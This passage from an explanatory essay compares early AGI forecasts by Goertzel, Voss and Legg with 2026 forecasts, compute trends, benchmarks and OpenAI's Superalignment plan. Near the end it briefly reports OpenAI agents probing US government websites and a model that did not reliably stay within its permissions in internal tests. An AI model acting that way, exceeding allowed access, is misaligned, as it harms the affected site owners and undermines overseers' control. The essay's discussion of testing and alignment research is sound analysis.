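A forecaster can keep slippage at zero by never changing the date, so Legg's consistency will look impressive only if AGI arrives close to 2028. Even then, one outcome can't show whether 50% was the right probability. He told Patel he expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

### Money, computing power, data or ideas

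Goertzel usually said he lacked money, and Voss says he lacks people. But neither could have raised enough money around 2000 to use the method that has since worked best, which is to train a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text.

Voss ran his 2002 prototype on a PC with a 2 GHz processor. If it completed two arithmetic operations per cycle, it did 4 billion a second, or roughly 1.3 × 10^17 a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The PC would have needed about 160 million years to do that many. To finish in three years, as long as Webmind's funding lasted, a company would have needed about 53 million of these PCs. At $1,000 each, they would have cost $53 billion, about 2,500 times what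 Webmind raised, and the company would still have had to make them work together on one model.

This calculation covers only one successful method, and a better learning procedure might reach the same ability with much less computation. Voss points out that people don't need 10 trillion words to learn a language. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from about a trillion operations a second to more than a quintillion, or 10^18. On the lowest estimate, 250 of Voss's PCs would have matched a brain, and Webmind could have afforded them, but on the highest it would have taken at least 250 million. Goertzel may therefore have been right that hardware had become "barely adequate" by 2001, but only for somebody who knew a method about as efficient as the brain's. Language models may need far more computation than this calculation suggests to reach AGI, since GPT-4 was not AGI.

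Laboratories obtained the computing power gradually. In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, Patel cites estimates that the computation used to train leading AI systems has roughly quadrupled every year for a decade, so today's systems use hundreds of thousands of times as much as those of the early 2010s.

The idea of learning language by prediction already existed in 2000. Ai's Hal learned partly by predicting the next character of a conversation, and Webmind tried to learn language from patterns in texts before it turned to handwritten grammar. Neither company had a method that kept improving with more text and computing power. Much of today's progress depends on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It makes training on enormous amounts of text practical.

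If Webmind's engineers had been given that paper in 1999, they could have trained only a small model, and they would have had little reason to think that a much larger one would do better. Researchers learned that larger models do better by building them, which took money. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, regards GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the decisive public evidence for Legg and Kurzweil's view about computing power and data. Before GPT-3, an investor could reasonably have doubted that view.

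Legg also had a theoretical reason to take prediction seriously. In Hutter's AIXI model, an ideal predictor becomes an ideal agent once it can search through possible actions and receive a reward for good results. No computer can run the ideal predictor, but Legg told Patel that a very good approximation would solve much of the problem of general intelligence. In his 2008 thesis, he had suggested testing intelligence by asking a system to fill in missing words. Developers now train language models in a similar way, though Legg did not claim to have foreseen the transformer.

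The early builders lacked computing power, data and a method that could use large amounts of both. More money would have helped mainly if they had spent it on finding such a method, but they thought they already had one.

### Voss and Goertzel on language models

Voss and Goertzel could reply that none of this concerns AGI, because they don't think language models are the route to it. Voss and Jovanović describe three limitations of these models. A language model represents a word or idea as a list of numbers derived from the words that appear around it in texts, and these numbers may not correspond to features of the thing itself. The list has the same length for every concept, simple or complicated. And the model stops learning when its training ends, so conversations don't permanently change it. Voss concludes that such systems "inherently lack key abilities" and cannot achieve AGI.

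Goertzel's objection is narrower, because he thinks language models could be one component of an AGI. Others share the doubt. According to Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, a summary of a May 2025 *New York Times* article, many scientists thought AGI required a new idea that would take the industry years to develop even if it arrived tomorrow.

Legg agrees with part of Voss's diagnosis. He told Patel that language models have something like working memory in the text they are processing, and something like long-term knowledge in what they learned during training. He said they lack the system in between, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He expected that fixing this would take a change of architecture, and that creative problem-solving would require a search through possible solutions, but he saw no "big blockers".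 Legg would add the missing memory to the present foundation, while Voss sees its absence as a reason to start from a different one.

Results from 2026 count against the strong version of Voss's claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The second score suggests that a system can adapt to something new within a task without changing what it learned in training, but it doesn't show that the system could accumulate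 experience over months, as an employee does.

Open-ended research has been harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. This was only two cases, and more capable models have since appeared. Still, the agents seem to have had more trouble with scientific judgement than with programming, and judgement is harder for developers to test.

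The argument may never have a clear winner, because developers now combine language models with search, tools and training by trial and error. If such a combination becomes AGI, its developers will say language models were the route, and Goertzel will be able to say they were not enough by themselves.

### The new forecasts beside the old

In their study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala distinguish plans from other predictions. A plan is a prediction that a particular scheme will succeed if someone carries it out. Goertzel and Voss mostly offered plans, while Legg predicts what the whole field will do. The closest modern counterpart to the early promises is therefore a company's target for its own work, such as OpenAI's aim, repeated in *Research acceleration* (2026), of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

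Public forecasts for the field differ by decades. In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. They also use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

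| Forecast | Target | Date | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, April 2001 | First complete Webmind | Within 9–24 months | New funding | "We believe" |
| Voss, December 2005 | AGI | Within 3–6 years | None stated | Convinced it would take less than ten years |
| Legg, June 2011 | Human-level AI | 2028 | No global catastrophe | 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated | Combined view of about 1,900 forecasters |
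| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI by a demanding definition | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median expert |

The later forecasts in the table express uncertainty better than Goertzel's "we believe". But they still predict such different things that their dates can't simply be averaged.

Today's forecasters can also use measured trends, which Webmind never had. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. AI Futures, a group whose forecasts are among the faster ones, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

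Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, counting from March 2026, models would reach a working year in mid-2028. If each takes seven months, close to the average rate for 2019 to 2025, they would get there in spring 2030. But METR warns that results from its tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so both calculations extend the trend beyond the range where anyone has measured it. A program that completes half of such tasks also would not necessarily be able to do everything a person can.

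Commercial success is also better evidence of progress toward AGI now than it was in 2000. Webmind's products used its AI Engine less and less, and Voss's call-centre system depended on handwritten rules, so sales were weak evidence for either design. Today's companies sell access to the same models they hope to develop into AGI. When a customer uses one model to write a program, translate a contract and analyse a spreadsheet, that is some evidence that the model is general, though not that it has human-level ability.

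Far more money is also being invested now. In the Limitless interview, Patel speaks of hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips. This removes the obstacle Goertzel complained of most, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is near. Investors also backed Webmind during a boom, and data centres may be profitable even if AGI takes decades.

The most important difference may be that outside groups now test AI systems. Webmind's engineers judged their own design against textbooks, and the psycholinguist who judged Hal read a transcript from a program with a vocabulary of about ten words. METR, the ARC Prize Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute can now run their own tests on leading models, so a company is no longer the only source of evidence about its program. These groups depend on developers for early access and cannot test everything.

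### Who decides that AGI has arrived

None of these tests is an agreed acceptance test for AGI. Legg tried to provide a mathematical foundation for one in the years after he left Webmind, which had no IQ test for its program. He and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ with suitably limited rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well if it succeeds in many environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

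As Legg told Patel, no computer can calculate this score exactly. The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it, and nobody has shown which machine is the right one. If a different machine shortens an environment's description from 20 bits to 10, that environment's weight in the score grows about a thousandfold. Two researchers who accept the formula but choose different machines could therefore rank the same AI programs differently.

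Legg now prefers to compare machines with people, using a test described in The Decoder. A system would first have to pass a broad set of tasks that people can typically do. Teams of people with full access to its details would then spend months looking for a task it fails. If they found none, Legg would accept that it had reached AGI. This is much closer to a real acceptance test than anything the early builders offered, and outsiders could carry it out. But the field would still have to agree on the tasks, who should search for failures and for how long.

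Others define AGI differently. Longterm Wiki reproduces what appear to be the Metaculus criteria for a general AI system, which include passing a demanding Turing test, averaging at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, and assembling a model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, so a program that could do every office job but not control a robot would fail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues that beating most untrained people most of the time is not enough. He wants a machine at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation has said that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score does not amount to a claim that the model is AGI.

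Developers also still grade much of their own progress. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that by its own measurements it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming an intermediate target and a date in advance, which Voss did not do for his program's next age level. But an outside examiner might have set a stricter standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

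Progress in mathematics is easier to agree on because a computer can check a formal proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with formal proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors. No comparable procedure can check whether a system has become a good researcher, a job that also involves choosing worthwhile questions.

Forecast dates still depend on conditions. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The company said it would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI's dates may now depend on its own safety work, as Goertzel's depended on investors. If OpenAI misses March 2028, it could reasonably blame the pause, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the delay the pause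 had caused.

### How much the old failures should count

There are good reasons to think the failures around 2000 are weak evidence about current forecasts. A few small teams tried designs that nobody had shown to work, on computers that could not have run the methods now in use. Their results are not a fair sample of what companies with far more computing power can do. Legg came from the same circle and formed his forecast in the same years, but he used a different argument and arrived at a much later date, which may turn out to be about right.

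Forecasts of slow progress have failed too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it at the time of the survey. Over the same year, their median date for machines that could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, a slippage of about −13. Someone who remembered only Webmind and Adaptive AI would have expected the forecast dates to be too early.

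Longer forecasts don't always have better foundations either. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi discusses the estimate by Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that overcoming the main weaknesses of AI agents will take about a decade. Karpathy explained that he had 15 years of experience with predictions and that "it feels like a decade". His experience gives the estimate some weight, but a listener has no better way to check it than to check Goertzel's.

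The old failures are arguably still a warning, because Webmind's team underestimated how much work it had yet to discover, and money doesn't remove that problem. OpenAI has a system that it considers able to do research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. To become a researcher, the system may only need to handle longer tasks with fewer mistakes, or it may need abilities that nobody has yet listed. OpenAI's schedule left about 18 months for this step. If the step turns out to take twice as much work as OpenAI now expects, the researcher will arrive in about September 2029 at the same pace.

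Selection and the need to attract investors still favour early dates. These pressures most affect OpenAI's target for its own work. They affect Metaculus less, since its forecasters mostly have no product to sell, and hardly affect METR's measurements of what models can already do.

### A four-year deadline for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set a date for solving another unformulated problem: how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by July 2027.

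The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align this first researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for problems in models' behaviour and internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods could detect them. OpenAI set a four-year deadline, though it admitted that it needed scientific breakthroughs and would probably add "entirely new research areas" as it learned more. Voss, by contrast, had claimed that only engineering remained.

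OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community". This is better than letting the company decide for itself, but it is still far from an agreed test, because OpenAI did not say who belonged to the community, how many members it had to convince or what evidence would be enough. Leike said in an interview about the project that he did not think anyone knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He hoped instead to align the next generation of models, which he considered a substantially easier problem, and to have those models help align the generation after.

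The promise also depended on computing power that OpenAI controlled. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the work over the next four years. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether this meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20%. Goertzel could say that investors had refused him the money he asked for, whereas OpenAI's team did not get the computing power its own company had publicly promised.

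Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. This happened less than a year into the team's four-year schedule, so it is weak evidence about whether the team could have met its deadline with the promised resources.

OpenAI's main dated research target is now to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This resembles the first step of its 2023 plan, but that plan's deadline was for solving alignment. On safety, OpenAI has been setting conditions for particular models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI can repeat such a test on each new model, and outsiders could run it too. But passing the test would not show how to control a model much smarter than the people testing it, the problem OpenAI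 had hoped to solve by July 2027.
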